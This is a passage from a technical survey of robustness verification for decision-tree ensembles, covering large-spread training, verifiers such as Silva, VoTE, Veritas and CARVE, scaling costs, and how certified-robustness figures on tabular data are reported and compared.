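Ordinary training does not produce such models. In the random forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained with scikit-learn, any two trees already violated the condition, because the trees kept splitting the same important features at the same places. Simply discarding trees therefore doesn't work. Even where it could, they prove that finding a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard. Their procedure combines selection with repair:

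1. Train a forest with more trees than needed, up to six times as many, and start from one tree picked at random.
2. Add the tree with the fewest features in conflict with the trees chosen so far.
3. For each pair of thresholds that are too close, draw a random amount, then lower the smaller threshold and raise the larger one by that amount. Repeat until no conflicts remain, or discard the new tree after a set number of rounds.
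4. Stop when the ensemble has m trees. If the forest runs out first, training has failed.

In the timing experiments, the random amount was between ε and 1.5ε, and the limit was 500 rounds. The published pseudocode moves the thresholds without recomputing the leaves, which probably reduces accuracy somewhat.

Larger ensembles are harder to repair, so the procedure can also divide the features into groups and train part of the ensemble on each group. Trees from different groups share no features, so they cannot conflict. But with six groups, as in the timing experiments, each tree can use only a sixth of the features.

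Ensembles of up to 75 trees took at most 145 seconds to train. With 101 trees of depth 6 at the largest ε, training took 13 seconds on REWEMA, a malware dataset, and 1,835 seconds on the webspam data.

### Accuracy and verification time against Silva

Calzavara and colleagues compared large-spread ensembles with ordinary random forests of the same size, which they verified with Silva under a limit of one second per input. These are results for 101 trees of depth 6 and L-infinity changes:

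| Dataset | Features | ε | Accuracy, forest | Accuracy, large-spread | Verified accuracy, forest | Verified accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 784 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 67% ± 5 | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt vs. dress | 784 | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 51% ± 1 | 89% |
| REWEMA | 630 | 0.005 | 98% | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| REWEMA | 630 | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
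| webspam | 254 | 0.0002 | 94% | 91% | 88% | 90% |
| webspam | 254 | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

On the image datasets, verified accuracy rose by at least 22 points and accuracy fell by at most 4. The malware and spam results are much less favourable. On REWEMA at ε = 0.005, the large-spread ensemble lost nine points of accuracy and gained one point of verified accuracy, and the changes were the same on webspam at ε = 0.0006. Silva also verified the ordinary forests on these two datasets with no visible uncertainty, so they did not need the large-spread restriction to be verifiable.

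Calzavara and colleagues found that the large-spread models relied more on categorical features and on features with widely scattered values. A likely reason is that a threshold between two widely separated values can move without changing how the tree sorts the training data.

The time comparison uses the MNIST models at ε = 0.015, where Silva had the most trouble. Of about 4,200 test images, Silva left 434 undecided with a limit of one second per image, 190 with 60 seconds and 166 with three minutes. Extending the limit to ten minutes did not reduce the number further. With 60 seconds per image and 64 GB of memory, Silva needed 14,448 seconds for the whole test set. CARVE decided every image in 129 seconds and used 0.03 GB. But Silva ran on the ordinary forest and CARVE on the large-spread one, so the difference reflects both the model and the tool.

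### Boosted models with spread thresholds

Majority voting makes the attacker's choice simple, because every wrong vote counts the same. In a boosted model each leaf has its own value, so the attacker may have to choose between a leaf that takes a small perturbation to reach but changes the score little and one that takes a larger perturbation but changes it a lot. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by three of the same researchers and Claudio Lucchese, extends the method to this case.

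For L-infinity, the attacker has no shared budget to divide among the trees and can take the best reachable leaf in every tree. The tree-by-tree sum is therefore the exact worst-case score, and verification takes time proportional to the number of nodes. A verifier that starts from this sum, such as Veritas, would have the exact worst-case score as its bound before expanding any state.

For L1, L2 and the other norms with a shared budget, the problem is still NP-hard for large-spread ensembles. The proof uses one stump per feature, and such an ensemble is always large-spread because no two trees share a feature. The verifier instead uses dynamic programming to build a table of the highest gain available from the first i trees with budget q, choosing at most one leaf from each tree. The table requires whole-number distances, so the method multiplies them by a power of ten, then rounds the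 distances down and the budget up. This rounding keeps the certificates valid but causes some false alarms. Using more decimal places makes the table larger.

The paper also claims NP-hardness for L0, but its proof does not support this. The proof represents an integer s by a tree that tests s separate features, so the model grows exponentially with the number of digits in s, whereas an NP-hardness proof requires polynomial growth. The paper's own algorithm takes polynomial time for L0, because its running time grows in proportion to the number of features that may change, which cannot usefully exceed the number of features in the model.

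The training condition is stricter for L0, though, because an attacker can set a changed feature to any value. Spacing thresholds apart therefore doesn't help, and an ensemble can meet the definition only if no two of its trees share a feature.

For training, the researchers modified LightGBM so that once a tree has used a threshold, later trees cannot split the same feature within 2ε of it. They tuned ordinary and large-spread models separately and allowed Silva, or the integer program for L0 and L1, ten seconds per input on the ordinary models. Some of the results at the largest ε tested for each norm are:

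| Dataset | Norm | ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Verified accuracy, ordinary | Verified accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L-infinity | 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 68% ± 21 | 88% |
| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 85% ± 10 | 97% |
| webspam | L-infinity | 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 79% ± 18 | 96% |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1 | 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 72% | 66% |
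| MNIST | L0 | 3 features | 99% | 99% | 44% ± 21 | 96% |
| webspam | L0 | 3 features | 99% | 96% | not determined | 79% |

Under L-infinity, the large-spread restriction did not measurably reduce the accuracy of boosted ensembles, although it did reduce that of voting forests. The researchers suggest that boosting compensates because each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. The large-spread models are not necessarily more robust. On webspam, the ordinary model's verified accuracy was between 61% and 97%, so it could be higher or lower than the large-spread model's 96%. For L1 changes on Fashion-MNIST, where the solver finished, the ordinary model had both higher accuracy and higher verified accuracy.

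A separate timing test used 500 inputs and ordinary models the same size as the large-spread ones. At the largest L-infinity radius, Silva took 3,448 seconds on Fashion-MNIST and 2,142 on webspam, while the new verifier, CARVE-GBM, took 4 seconds on each. CARVE-GBM had no advantage on MNIST, where it took 3 to 13 seconds and Silva took 1 to 4. For L0 changes on webspam, integer programming took 902 seconds and CARVE-GBM took 2.

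### Certificates for smoothed stumps

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier into one that returns the class the original predicts most often when random noise is added to the input. If the majority is large enough, the smoothed prediction is guaranteed not to change within some radius of the input. This majority is usually estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, compute the majority exactly for ensembles of stumps. Because the noise is independent across features, dynamic programming can build up the distribution of the total score one feature at a time, with leaf values rounded to a grid.

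In the running example, suppose uniform noise of up to 0.2 in either direction is added to each coordinate of (0.5, 0.5). The score is positive if x1 falls outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55, which has probability 0.75, and x2 exceeds 0.58, which has probability 0.3. The negative class therefore has probability p = 1 − 0.225 = 0.775, and the certified L1 radius is 2 · 0.2 · (p − 0.5) = 0.11. This radius applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original ensemble, so it is useful only if the smoothed classifier is the one deployed. On breast-cancer at an L1 radius of 1.0, Horváth and colleagues certified 83.9% of test inputs as correct and robust, compared with 64.2% for the stumps of Wang and colleagues. The method does not extend to arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees.

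### When the restriction is worth it

The large-spread condition limits how many trees can split on the same feature. If features run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, thresholds from different trees must be more than 0.1 apart, so at most ten trees can split on each feature. The diabetes data have eight features, which allows at most 80 tree-feature pairs, or 20 trees that each test four features. At ε = 0.3, the radius used for breast-cancer above, at most two trees can split on the same feature.

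The published experiments avoid this limit by using 254 to 784 features and small radii, so they provide little evidence about a credit table with 20 columns. Stumps are the better restricted model for such a table because they can be verified exactly at any ε, and any number of them can split the same feature.

The radius also has to be chosen before training. Above that radius, the tree-by-tree sum is still a valid bound for L-infinity but may not be exact, and making it exact at a larger radius requires retraining. Large-spread models are therefore a poor fit for finding r* for each input, or when the size of realistic changes is still in dispute.

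Neither set of experiments compared the restricted models with ordinary models checked by an approximate verifier. In the previous section, Veritas came close to r* on the webspam model. At a fixed ε, an approximate verifier leaves undecided only the inputs whose r* is above ε but whose certified radius is below it. If there are few such inputs, the ordinary model keeps its accuracy and the loose bound lowers its verified accuracy only slightly. Restricted models are more attractive when thousands of inputs need an exact answer after every retraining, or when an L0 or L1 budget makes the approximate bounds loose.

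An ordinary model can also meet the condition around a particular input. If no feature has thresholds from two different trees inside the perturbation region, the tree-by-tree sum is exact for that input, even if thresholds are close together elsewhere. The ensemble in the running example is not large-spread at ε = 0.1. But around the input (0.6, 0.5), x1 ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 and can cross only tree 2's threshold, so the sum gives the true worst-case score of +0.2 without any search.

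## Verification time as ensembles grow, and how to choose a tool

Verifying an ordinary ensemble can take anywhere from a fraction of a second to more than a day, and the number of trees alone does not predict how long. Integer programming solved one of the 1,000-tree models described earlier in under a second per input, but had not finished after a day on another of them.

### What drives the cost

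A verifier only has to consider the leaves that survive pruning. At each node, the perturbation region either lies on one side of the threshold or extends across it, and then both children survive. If each node that the region reaches has probability p of being such a node, a full tree of depth d keeps (1 + p)^d leaves on average:

| p | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
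| 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 57.7 |

A larger ε raises p, and depth is the exponent, so each increases the effect of the other. Each extra tree multiplies the number of ways to pick one surviving leaf from each tree.

Many of those combinations are impossible when trees split on the same features. The thresholds cut the region into cells, and all inputs in a cell reach the same leaves, so there are at most as many possible combinations as cells. The number of cells is the product, over all features, of one plus the number of distinct thresholds on that feature inside the region. In the running example at ε = 0.07, the region contains two thresholds on x1 and none on x2, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 cells. A fourth tree that splits x1 at 0.45 again would double the leaf combinations from four to eight but leave three cells. If the fourth tree instead split a new feature inside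 the region, there would be eight combinations and six cells.

This is one reason why a thousand shallow trees can be easier to verify than fifty deep ones. Suppose 1,000 trees of depth 2 test ten features, with 50 evenly spaced thresholds on each. A region that spans 4% of every feature's range contains about two thresholds per feature, so it has at most 3^10 = 59,049 cells. Fifty full trees of depth 10 contain 51,150 splits. If these are all different and spread evenly over the ten features, the same region contains about 205 thresholds per feature, and the upper bound rises to about 10^23 cells. The true number is far lower because a threshold deep in a tree affects only the inputs that reach its node, but it is still much larger than for the shallow trees. Each shallow tree also combines fewer features. In the extreme case of stumps, the score is a sum of single-feature terms, and a sort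 replaces the search.

Depth also slows related tasks. *PINE* (2026) describes a method that removes trees from a boosted model while preserving its predictions. For models with 30 trees, the method's average running time over 12 datasets rose from 3.8 seconds at depth 2 to 933 seconds at depth 5. The number of iterations rose only sixfold, so most of the increase came from slower iterations.

Shallow models are not always easier to verify, though. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani gave VoTE 60 seconds per MNIST image, it left 84 images undecided for a forest of 75 trees of depth 5, but only 20 for a forest of 50 trees of depth 10, even though the shallow forest has at most 2,400 leaves and the deep one up to 51,200. The likely reason is that shallow trees tend to give less decisive scores, so the verifier has to process more trees before it can rule out a change of class.

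Verifying properties of pairs of inputs takes even longer. The fairness verifier by Zhao and colleagues has to compare pairs of boxes, so a thousand boxes can require about half a million comparisons.

### The largest ensembles verified so far

These are among the largest ensembles on which a complete method has decided robustness. The share decided is the fraction of inputs that the method proved either robust or not robust within its limits.

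| Model | Tool | Trees | Depth | Features | ε | Time per input | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted, MNIST 2 vs. 6 | Integer program | 1,000 | 4 to 8 | 784 | Finds r* | 0.66 s | 100% of 500 |
| Boosted, HIGGS | Integer program | 300 | 4 to 8 | 28 | Finds r* | 44 min | 100% of 100 |
| Boosted, MNIST | VoTE | 150 | 10 | 784 | 1 grey level (0.004) | 0.7 s | 99.3% |
| Forest, MNIST | VoTE | 75 | 5 | 784 | 1 grey level (0.004) | 0.8 s | 99.2% |
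| Forest, MNIST 2 vs. 6 | Silva | 101 | 6 | 784 | 0.015 | 3.4 s | 95.5% |

The depths in the first two rows are the range across all models in that experiment. The times for VoTE and Silva are averages per test image, so a few hard images account for much of each average.

The table leaves out VeriGB's 500-tree house-price model (84% decided), where only a few features could vary, and the 800-tree result of Varshney and colleagues, which concerns sensitivity.

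Methods that compute bounds can be far faster. For example, Veritas took 1.45 seconds per input on HIGGS. These methods return a certified radius for every input, so the share of inputs they decide depends on the ε being checked.

Devos and colleagues also tested models of 50 to 400 trees with no perturbation region, looking for the highest output over the whole input space. Pruning removes nothing in this setting. Veritas gave tighter bounds than merging on all four tabular datasets, at every size and depth tested. These bounds can be useful for a large model even if they don't determine its exact maximum.

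### Model size and training method

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, July 2025) has the most direct measurements of how verification time grows as ensembles grow. They used the open-source solver SCIP to solve Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program on six datasets, including German credit records, Adult census data and card fraud. The first experiment used random forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths from 3 to 9. For each forest, an automatic search found the ε at which attacks succeed on about 10% of correctly classified inputs. The reported time is the solver time during that search.

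Verification time grew "exponentially or with some large polynomial" in both depth and the number of trees. The paper's conclusion calls the growth exponential, but five values of each setting are hardly enough to distinguish exponential from polynomial growth. Time would probably have grown faster with depth at a fixed ε, because deeper forests generally had a smaller ε on the Adult, credit and fraud data, which made the solver's problems easier.

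The second experiment compared eight training methods after tuning each one's settings. Verification took 0.1 to 1,000 seconds in total per test set. Test sets ranged from about 36 rows for the wine dataset to 2,000 for the three largest datasets, so part of the difference in time between datasets comes from the number of inputs. A total of 1,000 seconds for 2,000 rows is half a second per row.

Boosted models were about ten times faster to verify than forests, and Gerlach and colleagues doubt that differences in model size explain the whole gap. Cascioli and colleagues also found boosted models faster. With integer programming, verifying 10,000 inputs from the covtype forest-cover data took 7.7 minutes for a boosted model and 5.6 hours for a forest, but the forest had trees of depth 10 instead of 6 and was tested with an ε three times as large. The pattern is not general, since Silva found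 boosted CatBoost models harder to verify than forests on the Sensorless data.

Verification can take up most of the time needed to develop a robust model. The two kinds of robust forest that had the best robustness for their training time took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, and tuning requires verifying a model for every candidate setting. Gerlach and colleagues suggest using an approximate verifier or fewer inputs during tuning, but the final model still needs full verification.

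### VoTE and memory

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) kept VoTE's search algorithm and measured its memory use. Because the search is depth-first, its memory grows only linearly with the number of trees, whereas Silva has to store its open boxes.

The new parts of the tool make comparisons fair and allow parallel runs. A converter translates Silva's models into VoTE's format and back, then checks that the result equals the original. This exposed a difference in how the tools store leaf values: Silva saves integers and normalises them during analysis, so VoTE had to do the same. Both tools then ran on identical MNIST models with a limit of 60 seconds per image on one core:

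| Model | Trees × depth | Time, Silva | Time, VoTE | Memory, Silva | Memory, VoTE | Undecided, Silva | Undecided, VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 25 × 10 | 51 s | 21 s | 4,479 MB | 96 MB | 0 | 0 |
| Forest | 50 × 10 | 6,664 s | 4,101 s | 51,344 MB | 127 MB | 33 | 20 |
| Forest | 75 × 5 | 9,710 s | 7,860 s | 51,328 MB | 68 MB | 91 | 84 |
| Boosted | 50 × 10 | 2 s | 2 s | 81 MB | 141 MB | 0 | 0 |
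| Boosted | 150 × 10 | 7,745 s | 6,795 s | 34,589 MB | 231 MB | 73 | 68 |

The speed advantage is modest, but the memory advantage reaches a factor of 755. Whenever the tools decided the same number of images, they also found the same number to be robust. This suggests that the earlier disagreement of up to 3.6 percentage points arose because the models were trained separately.

Low memory use makes it practical to check many inputs at once. With 32 cores, verifying the 75-tree forest took 296 seconds instead of 7,860 and used 104 MB. But 95 images remained undecided instead of 84, probably because the parallel runs slowed one another down. So the share of images decided under a time limit depends partly on how busy the machine is.

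VoTE can also check other properties. In one test, researchers trained 45 boosted models, each with 200 trees of depth 10, to imitate neural networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. They removed every training example that broke one of ten safety requirements. VoTE still found seven violations, so removing those examples did not guarantee a compliant model. Most checks took about a second, and the longest took about ten minutes.

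### Thousands of inputs on one model

Checking a test set repeats almost the same search thousands of times. Cascioli and colleagues noticed that counterexamples for one model tend to change the same few features. On MNIST and webspam, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of 10,000 counterexamples. Their method learns these features from the first few hundred inputs:

1. Find counterexamples for 100 inputs and rank the features by how often they change.
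2. Keep the top 5% of features, fix all others at their original values, and prune the trees accordingly.
3. Test the selection on the next 100 inputs. If the restricted search misses more than 15 counterexamples that the full search finds, enlarge the selection to 10%, then 20%, 30% and finally 40%.
4. Run the restricted search on the remaining inputs.

A counterexample from the restricted search is valid for the full model, because the fixed features keep their original values. If the search finds none, the input is not proven robust, because a counterexample may require changing a fixed feature. The restricted search missed a counterexample for 6.4% of inputs on average and 11.8% in the worst case, so the reported robust share could be too high by that many percentage points if these inputs are counted as robust.

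The "mixed" version runs the full search whenever the restricted one fails or times out. This restores the guarantee for yes-or-no questions, provided that the full search finishes. These are average times for 10,000 inputs:

| Dataset | Model | Search | Full | Restricted only | Mixed | Inputs needing the full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | Forest | Integer program | 5.6 h | 13 min | 51 min | 11.4% |
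| MNIST | Boosted | Integer program | 20 min | 3.2 min | 3.6 min | 2.1% |
| webspam | Boosted | Veritas | 26 s | 11 s | 13 s | 10.1% |
| HIGGS | Forest | Veritas | 60 min | 4.4 min | 25 min | 13.7% |
| vehicle | Forest | Veritas | 44 min | 7.5 min | 42 min | 33.6% |

The speedups are mostly in finding counterexamples, because the radii were large and few inputs were robust. On MNIST, where ε was 0.3, the integer program found a counterexample for nearly every boosted-model input that the restricted search had missed. The mixed version doesn't speed up verification of robust inputs, since proving robustness requires the full search. It adds little time, because the restricted search was limited to 1 second with the integer program and 0.1 seconds with Veritas.

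The mixed version is also unreliable for measuring r*. Its counterexample may be further away than the nearest one, so the average distance comes out too high even with an exact solver.

Other shortcuts keep the guarantee. Gerlach and colleagues store the closest known counterexample for each input, so when ε changes, the solver needs to run only on inputs whose stored counterexample lies outside the new radius. Certificates can also cover neighbouring rows, which helps with tables that contain many near-duplicates. If an input has a certified L-infinity radius R, any row at distance t < R receives the same prediction and has a certified radius of at least R − t, because the ball of radius R − t around it lies inside the first one.

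### Working through a test set

For a fixed ε, it makes sense to use the fast methods first and leave the complete solver only what they cannot settle:

1. **Run a short attack.** Replay any counterexample in the original library, then record the input as refuted.
2. **Compute the tree-by-tree sum.** If it is below zero, the input is certified.
3. **Tighten the bound.** Merge one or two levels, or run Veritas for a second or so. Stop when the bound falls below zero or Veritas finds a counterexample.
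4. **Send the rest to a complete solver** with a limit of minutes per input. Record whatever it cannot finish as undecided.

In the running example, an attack can settle ε = 0.1, the sum settles ε = 0.04, and merging trees 1 and 2 settles ε = 0.07, so step 4 is not needed.

The order of the first two steps depends on how fast the attack is. In tests by Chen and colleagues, an attack that used only predicted labels took 2.18 seconds per input on breast-cancer data, while the exact solver took 0.012 seconds. On HIGGS, the attack took 3.8 seconds and merging took 1.29 seconds. With an attack this slow, the sum should come first, and a very small model can go straight to the complete solver. Veritas's weighted search or the restricted search is a better choice for step 1 than a label-only attack.

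The savings are large for big models. At 44 minutes per input, finding r* for 10,000 HIGGS inputs would take about 305 days on one machine. Veritas would produce certified radii for all of them in about four hours. If those radii and an attack left 5% of the inputs undecided at the chosen ε, exact runs on those 500 would take 15 days, or about half a day on 32 machines.

### Choosing a tool

| Tool | Returns | Models | Regions | Complete | Published run |
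|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program (Gurobi, SCIP) | r* and the nearest counterexample, or yes/no at ε | Boosted, forests | L-infinity, L0, L1, linear constraints | Yes, up to solver tolerance | 2025, SCIP |
| SMT (Z3, VeriGB) | Proof or counterexample at ε | Boosted, forests | Anything that linear constraints can describe | Yes | 2026, Z3 |
| VoTE | Proof or a box of counterexamples | Boosted, forests | Boxes | Yes | 2021, version 0.2.1 |
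| Silva | Possible labels, or a box of counterexamples | Boosted, forests | Boxes, one-hot groups | Yes, for boxes | 2023 |
| Merging | Upper bound on the score, certified radius | Boosted (XGBoost) | Boxes; other norms with an extra check | Only after merging all trees | 2021 |
| Veritas | Upper and lower bounds, counterexamples | Boosted, forests | Boxes, plus constraints | Yes | 2024 |
| CARVE | Robust or not, at ε | Large-spread voting forests only | L-infinity, L0, L1, L2 | Yes, for those models | 2023 |

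For norms other than L-infinity, Silva may flag robust inputs as vulnerable, so Calzavara and colleagues limited their comparison with it to L-infinity.

SMT is the first choice for a model with few features and rules that link them, since each rule can be added to the formula as a constraint. The integer program suits computing the exact radius. VoTE is the better complete tool for box regions when memory is limited or many cores are available. Veritas is the best starting point for boosted models with hundreds of trees, because it still gives a valid bound if stopped early.

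The last column gives the date of a published experiment, so the code may no longer be maintained in 2026. Before adopting a research tool, a team can check its latest commits and whether it reads models saved by the current version of the training library. The three-tree example makes a quick installation test, in which a complete verifier should report r* = 0.08 and the tree-by-tree sum should stop at 0.05. Z3, Gurobi and SCIP are general-purpose solvers, so a team that writes its own encoding for one of them depends less on the upkeep of a research project. It then has to test the encoding itself, for example by running a second tool on a sample of inputs.

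### Signs that a run is in trouble

Calzavara and colleagues ran Silva for up to ten minutes per image on the 101-tree forest. Silva left 342 images undecided with 4 GB of memory, 216 with 32 GB and 168 with 100 GB. If memory use climbs steadily, a longer time limit will not help. The alternatives are to switch to a depth-first tool such as VoTE, or to split the region and verify the parts one after another.

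**The bound stops improving.** If the upper bound stays just above zero while the list of open states grows, many combinations usually have nearly the same score. Splitting the region at a threshold or processing the trees in another order may help. If neither does, a slightly smaller ε may still yield a certificate.

**Longer time limits settle very few additional inputs.** On the same forest, raising Silva's limit from 60 to 120 seconds per image took roughly six minutes of extra computing for each additional image settled, and limits beyond three minutes settled no more. It makes sense to try another kind of solver on a few of the remaining inputs before extending the limit for all of them.

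**Running times on small ensembles don't predict those on large ones.** Cascioli and colleagues found that Veritas's time on MNIST forests jumped when the forests grew from 75 to 100 trees, so timing a few dozen inputs on the full model is safer than extrapolating from a smaller one. If most of those inputs time out, it is better to reduce the depth or the number of trees, or train one of the restricted models from the previous section, before running the whole test set.

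## Certified robustness figures on tabular data and how to read them

A verifier returns one answer per input, and papers summarize these answers in one or two numbers. What these numbers mean depends on which inputs are included, how large ε is in each column, and how undecided inputs are counted.

### Verified accuracy, certified radius and r*

A prediction is stable if it stays the same throughout the perturbation region. It is robust if it is also correct, in the definitions of Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*. Suppose a team checks 500 loan applications at a fixed ε:

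| | Stable | Can change | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 350 | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong prediction | 45 | 10 | 5 |

The verified accuracy is 350 out of 500, or 70%. If all 30 undecided applications with correct predictions are robust, the true share is 76%, so the result is an interval from 70% to 76%. The interval can be much wider. On one of VeriGB's digit models, 60% of the images were undecided.

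The share of stable predictions is a different figure, here between 79% and 86%. It includes wrong predictions that stay wrong. A model that gives every applicant the same answer has a stable share of 100%, so this figure means little without the model's accuracy.

Papers also report an average radius. The mean r* averages the exact smallest changes, while the mean certified radius averages the proven lower bounds and so cannot exceed it. Averages avoid the choice of ε, but they can hide many inputs with almost no protection. Here are two models with ten correctly classified inputs each:

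| Model | r* of the ten inputs | Mean r* | Median r* | Robust at ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | eight at 0.001, two at 0.30 | 0.061 | 0.001 | 20% |
| B | all ten at 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 100% |

Model A has the higher mean, although a tiny change flips eight of its ten predictions.

Chen and colleagues report a mean certified radius of 0.253 for a robustly trained handwritten-digit classifier. At ε = 0.2, well below that mean, the model's verified accuracy is 78%. It classifies 98% of the test images correctly, so about a fifth of the images are classified correctly but have no proof of robustness at ε = 0.2.

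The mean r* limits the share of inputs that can be robust at a given ε. Because r* is never negative, the share of inputs with an r* of at least t is at most the mean divided by t, by Markov's inequality. If the mean r* is 0.03, at most 30% of the inputs can be robust at ε = 0.1.

The mean also depends on how the evaluation treats some inputs. If no allowed change flips an input's prediction, that input has no r*, and the average usually includes the upper limit of the search instead. Misclassified inputs can count as zero or be left out. If 10% of the inputs are misclassified, the mean is a tenth lower when they count as zero than when they are left out.

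### How robust training chooses splits

Ordinary training picks the split that best separates the training rows. Robust training scores each split by its worst case, given the rows an attacker could push across the threshold.

Suppose a split must separate eight applicants into those who repaid and those who defaulted. A split on x1 at 0.50 separates them perfectly, but one defaulter is at 0.48 and one repayer is at 0.53. At ε = 0.05, an attacker can move both across the threshold, so this split makes two errors in the worst case. A split on x2 misclassifies one applicant, but no one is within 0.05 of its threshold, so it still makes only one error under attack. Ordinary training chooses x1, while robust training chooses x2 because it accepts one training error to reduce the worst case from two errors to one. Real methods use the training loss or a measure of class purity instead of counting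 errors.

Finding the exact worst case for every candidate split takes a lot of computation, because each borderline row may or may not move to the other side. Chen and co-workers therefore used a heuristic to train the robust boosted models in the next table.

### Ordinary and robustly trained boosted models

The table compares Chen and colleagues' ordinary and robustly trained XGBoost models on the tabular datasets. All features range from 0 to 1. The last column shows the result of applying Markov's inequality to the robust model at the ε used in training.

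| Dataset | Training ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Mean r*, ordinary | Mean r*, robust | Robust at training ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.210 | 0.400 | no limit from the mean |
| diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.049 | 0.112 | at most 56% |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.030 | 0.036 | at most 36% |
| covtype | 0.2 | 87.7% | 84.7% | 0.028* | 0.046* | at most 23% |
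| HIGGS | 0.05 | 76.0% | 70.9% | 0.0028* | 0.0084* | at most 17% |
| webspam | 0.05 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 0.00076 | 0.015 | at most 30% |

Figures with asterisks are averages over 50 inputs.

Robust training roughly doubled the mean r* on breast-cancer and diabetes without lowering accuracy. Accuracy rose by about two test rows on each dataset, too few to count as an improvement. On ijcnn1, the mean r* rose by only a fifth, while the error rate rose from 2.0% to 4.1%. The HIGGS model lost five points of accuracy and still had a mean r* below 0.01.

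The training ε is a poor predictor of the radius the model achieves. The covtype model was trained with ε = 0.2, but at most 23% of the evaluated inputs can be robust at that radius. The mean r* exceeded the training ε only on breast-cancer.

These radii are exact. The certified radii that Chen and colleagues obtained by merging trees would also show the improvement, since they were about as close to r* for the robust models as for the ordinary ones.

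### Later training methods

Robust split rules work for single trees and forests as well as for boosting. GROOT, by Vos and Verwer, finds the best robust split at each node in constant time per candidate threshold. TREANT, by Calzavara and colleagues, minimises a worst-case loss numerically, which takes far longer. Meta-Silvae, by Ranzato and Zanella, goes beyond a split rule and breeds trees with a genetic algorithm that favours accuracy and verified robustness.

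*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach et al., July 2025) compares eight methods, including GROOT and TREANT but not Meta-Silvae. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack, in percent. "Robust forest" and "robust boosting" both use the heuristic split rule of Chen et al. "Robust stumps" are the boosted stumps of Andriushchenko and Hein.

| Dataset | ε | Forest | Boosting | GROOT forest | Robust forest | Robust stumps | Robust boosting |
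|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 | 97 / 86 | 93 / 84 | 97 / 86 | 95 / 88 | 94 / 83 | 95 / 87 |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 92 / 83 | 85 / 80 | 94 / 92 | 94 / 88 | 92 / 90 | 91 / 80 |
| German credit | 0.06 | 73 / 70 | 69 / 66 | 70 / 69 | 74 / 71 | 73 / 72 | 73 / 70 |
| Adult census | 0.0033 | 85 / 84 | 81 / 81 | 85 / 84 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 |
| Malware | 0.007 | 58 / 41 | 56 / 45 | 59 / 58 | 60 / 57 | 60 / 60 | 59 / 46 |
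| Card fraud | 0.00015 | 77 / 10 | 76 / 3 | 77 / 76 | 76 / 73 | 78 / 78 | 74 / 41 |

The figures are medians over seven repetitions. The study defines accuracy under attack as requiring only a stable prediction, but the figures are probably verified accuracies, which also require the prediction to be correct. They never exceed the clean accuracy, and the study computes the attack success rate as one minus the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy, which makes sense only if both count correct predictions.

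Robust training made the largest difference on card fraud. Changes of 0.00015 per feature cut the ordinary forest's accuracy from 77% to 10%, while GROOT, which had the same clean accuracy, kept 76%. On Wine, German credit and Adult, an ordinary forest with well-chosen settings did about as well as the robust methods. Gerlach and colleagues tuned every method for both accuracy and robustness, which probably helped the ordinary forests.

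The fraud result is also odd. The study had chosen each ε so that about 10% of attacks on a tuned forest would succeed, but the forest in the table loses 87% of its correct predictions on card fraud and only 1% on Adult. The two experiments tuned their forests separately, so a forest's settings may affect its robustness as much as the training method does.

Gerlach and colleagues conclude that robust boosting did not improve robustness. Their table contradicts this on card fraud, where robust boosting reached 41% and ordinary boosting 3%. On the other five datasets, the difference was at most four percentage points.

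Of the 1,000 applicants in the German credit dataset, 700 are good credit risks, so a model that always answers "good" has an accuracy of about 70% at every ε. The best verified accuracy in the table is 72%, which reflects the data more than the training method. Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can gain robustness by mostly predicting the majority class.

TREANT was no more robust than GROOT on the three small datasets and did not finish on the others. On Ionosphere, TREANT took 2,905 seconds to train and GROOT took 0.5. Adding random noise to the training data was unreliable. On German credit it gave the highest clean accuracy, 78%, but the lowest verified accuracy, 50%.

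Large-spread models, which restrict the thresholds to make verification easy, lost zero to ten points of accuracy in the experiments described earlier. The July study did not include them.

### Why published figures are hard to compare

Two papers can report very different figures for the same dataset without contradicting each other. On breast-cancer, Calzavara and colleagues found an ordinary forest of seven trees robust on 92.6% of the test rows when the attacker could change one feature by 0.15. Andriushchenko and Hein let the attacker change every feature by 0.3, and their ordinary boosted trees had a robust error of 81.0%, meaning only 19% of rows were robust.

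The mean r* is 0.400 on breast-cancer and 0.036 on ijcnn1, but these are fractions of different ranges, so the breast-cancer model is not necessarily eleven times as safe.

In the July study, ε varies 400-fold between datasets. It can also differ between two models for the same dataset. Chandra and colleagues tested an ordinary diabetes model at ε = 0.004 and a robustly trained one at ε = 0.036, so their counts of robustness violations do not show which model is more robust.

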